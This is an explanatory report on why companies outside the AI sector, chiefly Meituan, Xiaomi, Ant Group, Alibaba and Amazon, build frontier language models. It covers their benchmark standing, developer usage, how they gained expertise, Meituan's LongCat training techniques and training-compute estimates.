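# Why companies outside the AI sector build frontier AI models

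## Which companies outside the AI sector build large AI models?

Meituan is a Beijing company that delivers restaurant meals and sells hotel rooms and other local services through one app. Reuters compares it to DoorDash in the United States. On 30 June 2026, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, an AI model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). Shen (2026) reports in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* that this is about the size of the flagship model from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers.

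Several other companies that started in other industries also train large general-purpose models, including the phone and car maker Xiaomi, the payments company Ant Group, and the retailers Alibaba and Amazon. They compete with AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which exist to develop AI models. Meituan would still have its food delivery business if LongCat failed, while an AI lab has little to sell besides its models.

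### Basic terms

A language model takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large amount of text, repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Post-training then adapts the model to particular work, such as answering questions or writing software. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

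LongCat-2.0 is a mixture of experts, a design in which most of the parameters sit in separate blocks (the "experts") and a small routing component picks a few blocks for each token. About 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3%, are active, meaning used, for a given token, according to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model card (a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its design, test results and limits). Another 135 billion of the parameters are a kind of lookup table for short runs of tokens.

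The number of active parameters can vary from token to token. *LongCat-Flash-Chat* describes Meituan's first large model, which uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion of its 560 billion parameters for each token. The total determines how much memory a model needs, while the active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires. A model with a trillion parameters can therefore require less arithmetic per token than a much smaller one that uses all its parameters every time.

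Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter: one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct it. Meituan reports 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion tokens of pre-training text for LongCat-2.0, so training it took roughly 6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²), or 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out post-training and the extra work of relating distant parts of long texts to one another.

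A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches the best publicly available models or trails them by no more than about a year. A model can stop qualifying as better ones are released. In Meituan's own tests, its newest model, LongCat-2.5, scored between two models that Anthropic released in May and July 2026, which would put it well within this definition.

Developers let others use a model in two main ways. Some release it with open weights, which means they publish its parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Others keep the weights private and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. API customers usually pay by the token. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (Dotson, 2026) lists Xiaomi's September 2026 prices for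 its best model as $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, so using one as input would cost about six cents.

Meituan opened LongCat-2.5 to API customers on 2 November 2026. Yicai's *美团LongCat-2.5开源* (2026) reports that by 10 November the company had also published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the model commercially and train it further without asking permission.

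An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and fixing any errors. An AI assistant is a consumer product that takes requests in ordinary language and may search, order or book for the user. One example is Xiaomei, an app Meituan released in September 2025. A user can tell it to order a coffee, and it suggests nearby cafés with prices and delivery times.

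### What counts as an outside company

An outside company gets its main revenue from a business other than AI and had that business before it trained large models. Meituan clearly fits this definition. So does Xiaomi, which shipped 165.2 million smartphones and delivered 411,082 electric cars in 2025, according to *China's Overlooked AI Model Makers* (Tech Buzz China, 2026). Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, also fits.

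Amazon and Alibaba also count as companies outside the AI sector, but less clearly, because AI helps sell the cloud computing they already offered. Amazon started as an online bookshop, and retail still brings in most of its sales. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computers to other firms, and a growing share of that computing is for AI. In 2024 AWS accounted for about 17% of Amazon's sales and well over half of its operating profit. Judged by profit, Amazon would be mainly a computing company, but still not an AI lab, since AWS opened in 2006, long before anyone trained a model of this kind. Alibaba opened as an online marketplace in 1999 and added a cloud division ten years later, and commerce still brings in most of its revenue.

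ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Google are more useful as a comparison than as examples. Read literally, "outside the AI sector" includes them too, because they earn most of their revenue from advertising and did so before they trained large language models. But they have relied on machine learning for many years to rank posts, videos or search results, and they had large AI research groups before language models became a business, so their reasons for training models are fairly clear. Meituan also uses machine learning, to route its couriers, so it differs from them only in degree.

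DeepSeek is an AI lab, although its money came from outside the AI sector. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, whose co-founder Liang Wenfeng set it up in 2023 as a separate company to develop AI. StepFun, another Chinese developer, does not count as an outside company either, because it has no older business of its own. Tech Buzz China groups it with Xiaomi and Meituan because it also aims its models at phones and cars, but StepFun does this through partnerships with the makers of those devices.

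### The companies and their models

Five companies make up the core of the group. A dash in the table marks a cell without a confirmed figure.

| Company | Core business | First large model of the series | Recent model | Parameters (active per token) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | Food delivery, local services | LongCat-Flash-Chat (September 2025) | LongCat-2.5 (November 2026) | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | Open |
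| Xiaomi | Phones, cars, home devices | MiMo-V2-Flash (December 2025) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September 2026) | – (predecessor: 1.02 trillion, 42 billion active) | Open |
| Ant Group | Payments | Ling-Plus (March 2025) | Ling-2.6 and Ring-2.6 (June 2026) | About 1 trillion for the largest | Open |
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud computing | Tongyi Qianwen, or Qwen (April 2023) | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | – | Closed; many other Qwen models are open |
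| Amazon | Online retail, cloud computing | Nova (December 2024) | Ergo (by December 2026) | – | Open; Nova is closed |

Meituan set up its LongCat team in 2023 and had released its first large model by September 2025. The model's total size then nearly tripled within ten months. LongCat-2.5 is the same size as LongCat-2.0 but handles images and longer programming tasks better (TechNode, *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks*, 2026). Meituan trained it partly on repeatable exercises based on mistakes that agents had made in real use.

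Xiaomi has moved even faster. By August 2023 it was running a small 1.3-billion-parameter model on a phone, and in spring 2025 it published another small model, MiMo-7B. It released its first large model in December 2025 and three more at once in March 2026, including the flagship MiMo-V2-Pro and a model that generates speech, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Unveils Trio of Large AI Models in $8.7 Billion Bet* (2026). The next flagship, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to Xiaomi. The V2.6 series replaced it on 22 September 2026 and accepts text, images, video and sound. Xiaomi published the weights of both main versions, Pro and Flash, along with a much smaller model and research material, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026).

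Two days after that release, Luo Fuli, the head of the MiMo team, described a successor, MiMo-V3, with a new internal design, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi’s MiMo-V3 to adopt new architecture as HySparse2 cuts long-context costs* (2026). Xiaomi was still extending the V2.6 series on 20 November, when it gave some subscribers temporary access to a faster version, as TecStudio's *Xiaomi MiMo libera modelo UltraSpeed para assinantes Pro e Max* (2026) reported.

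Ant Group reached a trillion parameters earlier than either, with Ling-1T in October 2025. Its current generation has two lines, Ling-2.6, which answers immediately, and Ring-2.6, which reasons for longer first. Releasing a new version does not always require a company to pay for pre-training again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* that they made both lines by changing the internal design of the older Ling-2.0 base model and continuing to train it.

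Alibaba and Amazon, the two retailers with cloud divisions, have taken different approaches to releasing model weights. Alibaba became known among developers for publishing the weights of its Qwen models, but withheld those of Qwen4-Max in November 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Amazon kept Nova closed and later released Ergo with open weights. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), rated Ergo the best American open-weight model.

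Models from companies beyond these five are more mixed. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, develops the KAT-Coder models through a team called Kwaipilot. Kwaipilot's *KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev* describes an open, text-only version with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. This version is a specialist tool for programmers, so it falls outside the definition of a frontier model, whatever its quality. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social and shopping app also known as RedNote, published a general model called dots.llm1, with 142 billion parameters, in June 2025. The retailer JD.com has built models since 2023, first under the name ChatRhino and later as JoyAI.

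The South Korean search company Naver started early, with HyperCLOVA, a model of 204 billion parameters, in 2021. Around the turn of 2026, two other South Korean companies presented large models: the mobile operator SK Telecom presented A.X K1, with 519 billion parameters, and the electronics group LG presented K-EXAONE, with 236 billion. The Japanese retailer Rakuten is a doubtful case. It announced a model of roughly 700 billion parameters in December 2025, but it had built an earlier one, Rakuten AI 7B, from weights published by the French lab Mistral, which is much less work than training a model from scratch. Like Xiaohongshu, these Korean and Japanese companies belong in the group as builders of substantial models, although the models named here are too old to count as frontier models at the end of 2026.

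### Companies with a cloud business and companies without

Unlike Meituan, Amazon and Alibaba already sell computing by renting out machines in their own data centres. A firm that keeps its records on AWS or Alibaba Cloud can buy access to a model from the same supplier on the same bill. The cloud company also earns money when a customer prefers another developer's model. AWS sells access to Anthropic's models alongside Amazon's own, and a customer who downloads an open model still needs chips to run it. Naver, JD.com and ByteDance also have cloud divisions.

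Meituan has had no public cloud since it closed its small one in 2020. On an earnings call on 28 August 2026, its chief executive, Wang Xing, ruled out a business built on selling model output, saying, "We will not become a token factory." *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026) reports that Wang said the models would support the company's main business. *美团迭代国产芯片训练模型 模型主要服务公司主业* (Caixin, 2026) describes their purpose in the same way. One product that uses the models is Miaoshou, a tool that restaurant and shop chains, including the tea chain Guming, use to analyse their sales and manage their branches.

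The two kinds of company differ less sharply than Wang's remark suggests. Meituan sells LongCat-2.5 through an API, and it reported that a preview of LongCat-2.0 had become one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers many companies' models. But Meituan lacks data centres built for tenants, a sales force that deals with corporate IT departments, and customers who already rent its machines.

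Xiaomi is in a similar position. It sells API access and owns a minority stake in Kingsoft Cloud, a separately listed provider, but its main business is devices. Tech Buzz China notes that Xiaomi has not disclosed how much MiMo earns or how many paying API customers stay, so outsiders cannot tell whether those sales are substantial. Ant Group is an intermediate case because it runs no general-purpose public cloud, but Alibaba, which does, owns about a third of it.

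## How close do their models come to the best?

Most of the evidence suggests that the best models from companies outside the AI sector are three to six months behind the best public ones. The gap looks wider on very long tasks and on tests that developers cannot see in advance. The companies ran many of the tests themselves.

### The companies' own tests

Meituan compared LongCat-2.0 with five closed models on ten tests. In one of them, SWE-bench Pro, a model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a bug or missing feature. The score is the percentage of tasks in which the model's changes make the project's tests pass. LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5, against 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in May 2026. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests whether a model can complete tasks at a computer's command line, such as configuring a server or repairing a broken program.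 LongCat-2.0 scored 70.8 on that test, and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9.

Meituan measured LongCat's scores itself but took the Opus scores on both tests from Anthropic's report. An agent's score depends partly on its harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results, so two developers can get different scores from the same model. LongCat-2.0 trailed Opus 4.8 on all four tests where Anthropic supplied the Opus score, and beat it on three of the six where Meituan ran Opus itself. That difference could come from the subjects tested rather than from how Meituan ran Opus, because the four tests with Anthropic's scores cover programming and web research, while most of the other six cover mathematics, science, writing and following instructions. Outsiders could not easily check these results at first. The Decoder noted at the launch that Meituan had not yet put the weights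 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

Meituan places LongCat-2.5, released in November, between Opus 4.8 and its successor Opus 5, which was released in July according to Caixin. That would put Meituan three to six months behind Anthropic's Opus series. According to 快科技's *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5* (2026), LongCat-2.5 came first on four of the nine tests Meituan used. One was AutomationBench, a test of automated office work, where it scored 51.8 against 50.3 for Opus 5. Another was BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, where it scored 91.9, up from 79.9 for LongCat-2.0 four months earlier. It also came first on LongCatClawBench, which, judging by its name, is Meituan's own test.

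LongCat-2.5 does less well at programming and command-line work. 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026) reports that the model scored 38.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and below Opus 5. LongCat-2.0 scored higher, at 70.8, on version 2.1 because that version is much easier. Opus 4.8 scored 78.9 on version 2.1 but only 20.8 on version 4.0 when Amazon (2026) ran it for the launch of Ergo.

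Amazon's own results for Ergo vary widely with the test. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Ergo scored 74.2 and Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 75.2. On an internal Amazon set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Amazon considers its internal tests the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform for customers, because it kept their data out of training. But the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, so they may still resemble the work it trained Ergo to do. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese AI lab Moonshot, 65.4 to 58.6 on internal programming tasks, but lost to it 46.2 to 63.3 on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0.

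### Independent rankings

The research firm Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results into indexes. Raschka used one of these indexes to measure how far each open-weight model lagged in time, by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, so Amazon was about six months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so Moonshot was about three months behind.

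Raschka calculates December gaps only for these two models. But Kimi led all open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, so any open models from Meituan, Xiaomi or Ant Group on that index were also at least three months behind. This does not apply to Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed.

Raschka's dates also help assess Meituan's claim about LongCat-2.5. Meituan compared it with two Opus models and two from OpenAI, but not with Fable 5, which came out in June, or Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September. Leaving them out hides how many points LongCat-2.5 is behind the best model. The omission matters less for the gap in months, because if Fable 5 was the first closed model to match LongCat-2.5, the lag at release was just under five months, still within the range that Meituan's claim implies.

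Other measures of open-weight models as a group show similar gaps. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model capability, found that the best open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January 2026. The average difference in score was about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrives at 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete. METR expresses the length of a task as the time a skilled person would need for it. By Mozilla's calculation, the length of task that the best closed models complete half of the time doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

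2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour job, the best open model can manage a job of about seven hours. The difference matters little for shorter jobs.

The gap also changes with each round of releases. Mozilla reported that on 1 September the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Part of that difference may come from changes to the index itself, since Artificial Analysis changes its tests from version to version, but Anthropic had also released two stronger Fable models by then.

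All these figures may make open models look closer to the best than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can prepare a model for a public test deliberately, or accidentally if the questions end up in the training text. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, argues in the newsletter Interconnects that the Intelligence Index is probably a bit unrepresentative of the true frontier. But Lambert expects open models to stay close in programming, where developers have plenty of public code to train on and can check answers automatically. Meituan and Amazon also concentrate much of their testing on programming, so their strongest results may not carry over to other work.

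### Outside companies and AI labs in the same country

Meituan could be behind Anthropic because it is a delivery company, or because it is Chinese and has less access to advanced chips. Comparing it with Chinese AI labs helps separate these explanations. The table shows scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, for which both Meituan and Amazon have published results. Small differences in score mean little because Meituan tested its own model and Amazon tested most of the others.

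| Model | Developer | Type and country | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | AI lab, US | 65.2 | Independent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | AI lab, China | 63.3 | Amazon |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | AI lab, US | 58.3 | Amazon |
| Ergo | Amazon | Outside company, US | 46.2 | Amazon |
| LongCat-2.5 | Meituan | Outside company, China | 38.5 | Meituan |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | AI lab, China | 36.9 | Amazon |
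| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | AI lab, US | 12.9 | Amazon |

In both countries, the leading AI lab's model is far ahead of the outside company's, but the outside company matches or beats another lab. Meituan's model is roughly level with Z.ai's and far behind Moonshot's. Age does not explain the gap with Moonshot, because Moonshot released Kimi's weights two days after Meituan launched LongCat-2.5.

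Amazon's lead over Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is much smaller on the Agent Arena Index, which also rates models on agent tasks. Amazon's Ergo scores 1,108, four points more than Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). The index ranks Ergo fourth among open models and 32nd overall. Inkling 2 Small is better than Ergo at general chat.

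Nationality explains less than one might expect, at least for the leaders. By Raschka's figures, Amazon trails Anthropic by nearly twice as many days as Moonshot does, even though Amazon and Anthropic are both American and Moonshot is Chinese. Amazon has no shortage of chips, so something else must explain its lag.

Xiaomi's own results, reported by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, show MiMo-V2.5-Pro outperforming DeepSeek-V4-Pro on several tests, including one of professional work and one of agents. Beating one lab's model doesn't make Xiaomi the leader in China. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models on the Intelligence Index and finds that their lag fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. It attributes the change to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, all AI labs. Companies outside the sector have kept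 up with many of the Chinese labs, but they have not led the progress.

### How much developers use them

Meituan put its preview of LongCat-2.0 on the OpenRouter marketplace anonymously in late April 2026. By the end of June, the preview was in the overall top three. Among OpenRouter customers, it also ranked first for the month in Hermes, second in Claude Code and third in OpenClaw, three programs that let a model work as an agent. Only Opus 4.8 ranked higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. Developers didn't know Meituan had made the preview, so they presumably chose it for its results, its price or both.

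In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter by weekly tokens came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, all Chinese developers, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Xiaomi and Tencent, which earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments, both had large businesses before they built language models.

These rankings cover only one marketplace. They leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI or through a cloud provider, people who use an AI assistant in an app, and anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. Second place in Claude Code therefore means second among people who connect Claude Code to OpenRouter. Most Claude Code users have no reason to do that, because they can buy Claude from Anthropic.

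Price also distorts the counts, so a model can top the list even if it is far from the best. Anonymous previews on OpenRouter are usually free, and Franzen (2026), in *Meituan releases the open weights of its LongCat-2.5 LLM with vision*, notes that Meituan charges discounted rates for the newer model. A developer may try a free model for a month and leave once it is no longer free. Axios found that businesses use cheap models for routine programming, summaries and customer service, and keep the expensive ones for their hardest problems.

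A count of tokens also weights every token equally, whatever the task was worth. An agent may reread a long file at every step and use many tokens on one small repair. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. At that ratio, a cheap model must process 50 times as many tokens as an expensive one to earn the same revenue.

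Few people seem to run LongCat-2.0 themselves. Meituan's Hugging Face page for it showed only 1,479 downloads in a month, though few developers have enough memory for a model of its size. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a hosting company can serve thousands of customers from a single copy.

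## How does a delivery company learn to train such a model?

Meituan began by buying a team. In June 2023 it agreed to pay about $281 million for Light Year, a Beijing start-up that was only a few months old and had not released a model. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of Meituan, had set up Light Year to build a Chinese counterpart to OpenAI, but withdrew for health reasons. The start-up held roughly $285 million in net cash, so Meituan acquired its staff at almost no net cost.

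Light Year had itself acquired OneFlow, a small company that made software for training one model on many chips at once. A delivery company has little experience with such training. But OneFlow's founder, Yuan Jinhui, soon left to start another company, so the purchase explains only part of what Meituan could do two years later.

Meituan then worked mostly out of public view. By March 2025, Wang Xing had told investors about LongCat, an in-house model that employees already used. Meituan first made a large LongCat model available outside the company in September 2025, 26 months after the Light Year deal.

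Meituan followed with smaller releases, including models for images and for long reasoning, and had 19 of them on its Hugging Face page before it added LongCat-2.0. Some served as trials for parts of the next flagship. LongCat-Flash-Lite, with 69 billion parameters, already had the lookup table for short runs of tokens that LongCat-2.0 uses. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), also at Meituan, reduced the computation LongCat-Flash needed to relate distant parts of a text, so that it could handle up to a million tokens at a time.

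The LongCat-2.0 preview opened for testing on 24 April 2026, the same day DeepSeek released its V4 model, according to GMT8 Press (2026). LongCat-2.5, which builds on LongCat-2.0, followed in November. 秦 reports that Meituan trained it on several trillion tokens of long text, in sequences of up to a million tokens.

### Ant Group and Xiaomi took different routes

Ant Group's team dates its start to February 2025 and released the trillion-parameter Ling-1T about eight months later. The February date probably marks a reorganisation, because Ant had been developing language models for finance since 2023. It released Ling-Plus, with 290 billion parameters, in March 2025, and no team builds a model of that size from nothing in a month. Ant's eight months therefore aren't directly comparable to the much longer time Meituan took.

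Ant also worked up to its largest model in steps. In September and October 2025 it released three models with the same basic design and about 16 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The two smaller ones let Ant test the design before committing most of the computing.

Xiaomi gained expertise by hiring Luo Fuli, who leads its MiMo team. Luo had worked at DeepSeek and helped develop its V2 model, which introduced several techniques that Chinese developers now share. Luo confirmed the move in November 2025, a month before Xiaomi released its first large model, MiMo-V2-Flash. Training and testing such a model takes longer than a month, so either Luo had already been working there or colleagues had done much of the work. Xiaomi could also draw on its experience with a smaller model, MiMo-7B.

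### How LongCat-Flash saves computing

The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes Meituan's first large model in unusual detail. The model has 28 layers, each with 512 ordinary experts and 256 "zero-computation" experts, which return their input unchanged. In each layer, a router picks 12 of these 768 experts for each token. It can send tokens that are easy to predict mostly to zero-computation experts and use more ordinary experts for difficult ones.

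This explains why the number of active parameters varies from 18.6 to 31.3 billion. The lower figure corresponds to a token that gets no ordinary experts and the upper one to a token that gets twelve, so each ordinary expert adds about (31.3 − 18.6) / 12 ≈ 1.06 billion parameters, counted over all layers. Meituan aims for an average of eight:

18.6 + 8 × 1.06 ≈ 27 billion active parameters

Left alone, the router uses the empty experts too little. Meituan therefore adds a small bias to each ordinary expert's score and corrects it after every training step:

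change in bias = μ × (target share − actual share)

The shares are fractions of all the router's selections, and μ sets the speed of the correction. An expert that has received too many tokens becomes less likely to receive more. After about 20 billion tokens of training, the average number per token settled within 1% of eight, but individual tokens still varied widely, with a standard deviation of about three.

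Meituan tested the idea on a smaller model with about 6 billion active parameters. One version always used eight ordinary experts. The other chose twelve experts from the mixed pool, of which eight on average were ordinary, so both versions needed the same amount of computation. The second version had a consistently lower loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

The other main saving is in the time chips spend waiting. A large model's experts do not fit on one chip, so Meituan spreads them over groups of 32 chips. In each layer, a token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back, and chips often have nothing to compute meanwhile.

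LongCat-Flash has a shortcut that takes the experts' input from an earlier point in the layer. While that data travels, the chips can work on another block of the layer that every token passes through. The share of training time lost to this traffic fell from 25.3% to 8.4%. If the other work took as long as before, each training step became about 18% shorter. Meituan also trained smaller models with and without the shortcut, the largest with 193 billion parameters, and found almost identical loss curves, so the shortcut apparently didn't reduce quality.

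### Using small models to set up the large one

Before training starts, developers must choose settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far the parameters move at each step. A poor choice can ruin a training run, and testing dozens of settings on a model with 560 billion parameters is too expensive.

Meituan searched for good settings on a model with the same number of layers but an eighth of the width, which represented each token internally with 768 numbers instead of the full model's 6,144. Most of the computation grows with the square of the width, so each trial needed as little as 1/64 of the computation per token. Meituan then used published rules to convert the settings for the full model. It divided the learning rate and the variance of the random starting values by eight for most layers, but left both unchanged for the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

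Meituan also started the full model from trained values rather than random ones. It first trained a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies to make 28 layers. In a trial with a smaller model, the loss rose just after the stacking, then fell quickly and ended up below that of a model with a random start. Meituan found signs that training the half-size model for too long makes the large one learn less from each token.

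### Keeping the training run stable

Large training runs can fail after weeks of apparently normal progress. One risk comes from the router, which is trained both to send each token to the most suitable experts and to spread the work evenly, two goals that conflict. If the second goal dominates, the router starts to treat all experts alike, which defeats the purpose of having separate experts. Meituan measured how strongly each goal influences the router and recommends keeping the influence of the second below a tenth of that of the first.

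Another danger is that a few numbers inside the model grow extremely large, which often coincides with sudden jumps in the loss. Meituan added a small penalty for such values. It also lowered a constant called epsilon to 10⁻¹⁶ in the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. Epsilon normally only prevents division by zero, but in a large model the corrections to individual parameters become so small that an ordinary epsilon can outweigh them.

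The hardware can also produce wrong results without reporting an error. To catch this, Meituan made the whole calculation deterministic, so repeating a step gives the same result down to the last bit. The chips can then repeat part of their work, and any difference indicates a fault. The standard deterministic version of one routine was up to 50 times slower than necessary, so Meituan's engineers rewrote it.

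Small numerical errors could greatly affect a model's performance while barely changing its training loss. Two implementations of the same operation could produce losses that differed by a thousandth or less, yet the resulting models' test scores could differ by more than five percentage points.

Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days. The system recovered from all 20 faults during the run without human help. Productive training took up 98.48% of the time, so faults took up about 11 hours.

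### Sparse attention in LongCat-2.0

LongCat-2.0 can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a large software project. Inputs this long are difficult because of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. With full attention, a text of L tokens requires about L²/2 comparisons, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many.

Meituan started from a method that DeepSeek had published. A small component, the indexer, gives every earlier token s a rough score for its relevance to the current token t:

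score(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

Here kₛ is a short list of numbers describing the earlier token, each qⱼ describes one kind of information relevant to the current token, and wⱼ is the weight given to qⱼ. The model then computes attention only over the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, measured where this method loses time on Meituan's chips. The selected tokens are scattered in memory, and fetching them one by one used only about 4.5% of the available memory speed. The indexer, which still has to score every earlier token, took 26% of a layer's time with 4,000 tokens and 90% with a million.

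Meituan made three changes. One was to reserve about half of the 2,048 places for the first 16 tokens and the most recent 1,024, so the indexer now chooses tokens only for the remaining places. The reserved tokens sit next to one another in memory, so chips can read them in blocks, and they receive about 83% of the model's attention anyway.

The next change lets two neighbouring layers share one set of choices, which halves the indexer's work but requires training the indexer for both layers. On a test that hides a fact in a text of 128,000 tokens, models trained this way found the fact 96% of the time, compared with 70% for models that reused the choices without this training. With four layers per indexer, accuracy was 82%, so Meituan stopped at two.

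The last change applies only when the finished model processes very long texts. The indexer first scores pages of 128 tokens, then checks individual tokens only in the 1,024 highest-scoring pages. This makes the indexer about four times as fast at a million tokens. Below roughly 200,000 tokens, the extra step takes more time than it saves, so Meituan turns it off.

With the first two changes, attention layers trained 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as with DeepSeek's method. Quality did not drop in Meituan's comparisons. On a set of long-text tasks, the 69-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 with the new method and 58.5 with full attention. The 560-billion-parameter model improved by 1.7 points, but Zan and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter answers that more often fitted within the length limit. These comparisons used the two smaller models, so Meituan relied on the method continuing to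 work for LongCat-2.0, which is nearly three times the size of the larger one.

### How much computing the models needed

The rule of thumb of 6 × active parameters × training tokens allows a rough comparison of the three companies.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | 27 billion | 20 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ling-1T | About 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
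| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 billion | 27 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| LongCat-2.0 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Meituan roughly tripled its training compute between its first large model and LongCat-2.0, but LongCat-2.0 still took only about half the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. LongCat-2.0 is far better than GPT-4, so most of the progress since then must come from better methods and data. LongCat-2.0's training compute is also at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

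Leaving out attention makes little difference to these estimates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another developer's model, uses the same formula and puts the omitted attention at about 2% of the total. The share is larger for very long texts, but million-token sequences made up only around 1% of the data Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0, or hundreds of billions of tokens. Post-training is a bigger unknown because the three companies' token counts here exclude it.

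LongCat-2.5 probably needed much less new computing than its predecessor, LongCat-2.0. The two models are the same size, and if Meituan continued training from LongCat-2.0, each additional trillion tokens took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Several trillion tokens would take roughly a tenth as much computing as the original run, or somewhat more if attention over long sequences is included.

### Could Chinese chips have done this?

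Meituan says LongCat-2.0 is the first trillion-parameter model to complete training and inference on "a 50,000-chip domestic compute cluster", as quoted in The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so the claim matters beyond Meituan. No outsider has confirmed it, but arithmetic can show whether it is possible.

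If the run took 30 days, each chip had to perform

10²⁵ / (50,000 × 30 × 86,400) ≈ 78 trillion operations per second

The run probably took longer. In the model card, Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days". Two million would mean 40 days on 50,000 chips, and the required speed per chip would fall to 58 trillion operations per second. That fits the "more than a month" in *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's technical post that Tabbit, Meituan's own AI browser, carries on its website. Tabbit marks the post's figures as unverified.

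Meituan does not name the chips, but developers suspect they are Huawei's Ascend 910C because Meituan thanks the makers of HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. Tabbit adds that Meituan's machines form "supernodes", tightly connected groups of up to 48. Huawei sells a 48-machine system with 384 Ascend 910C chips.

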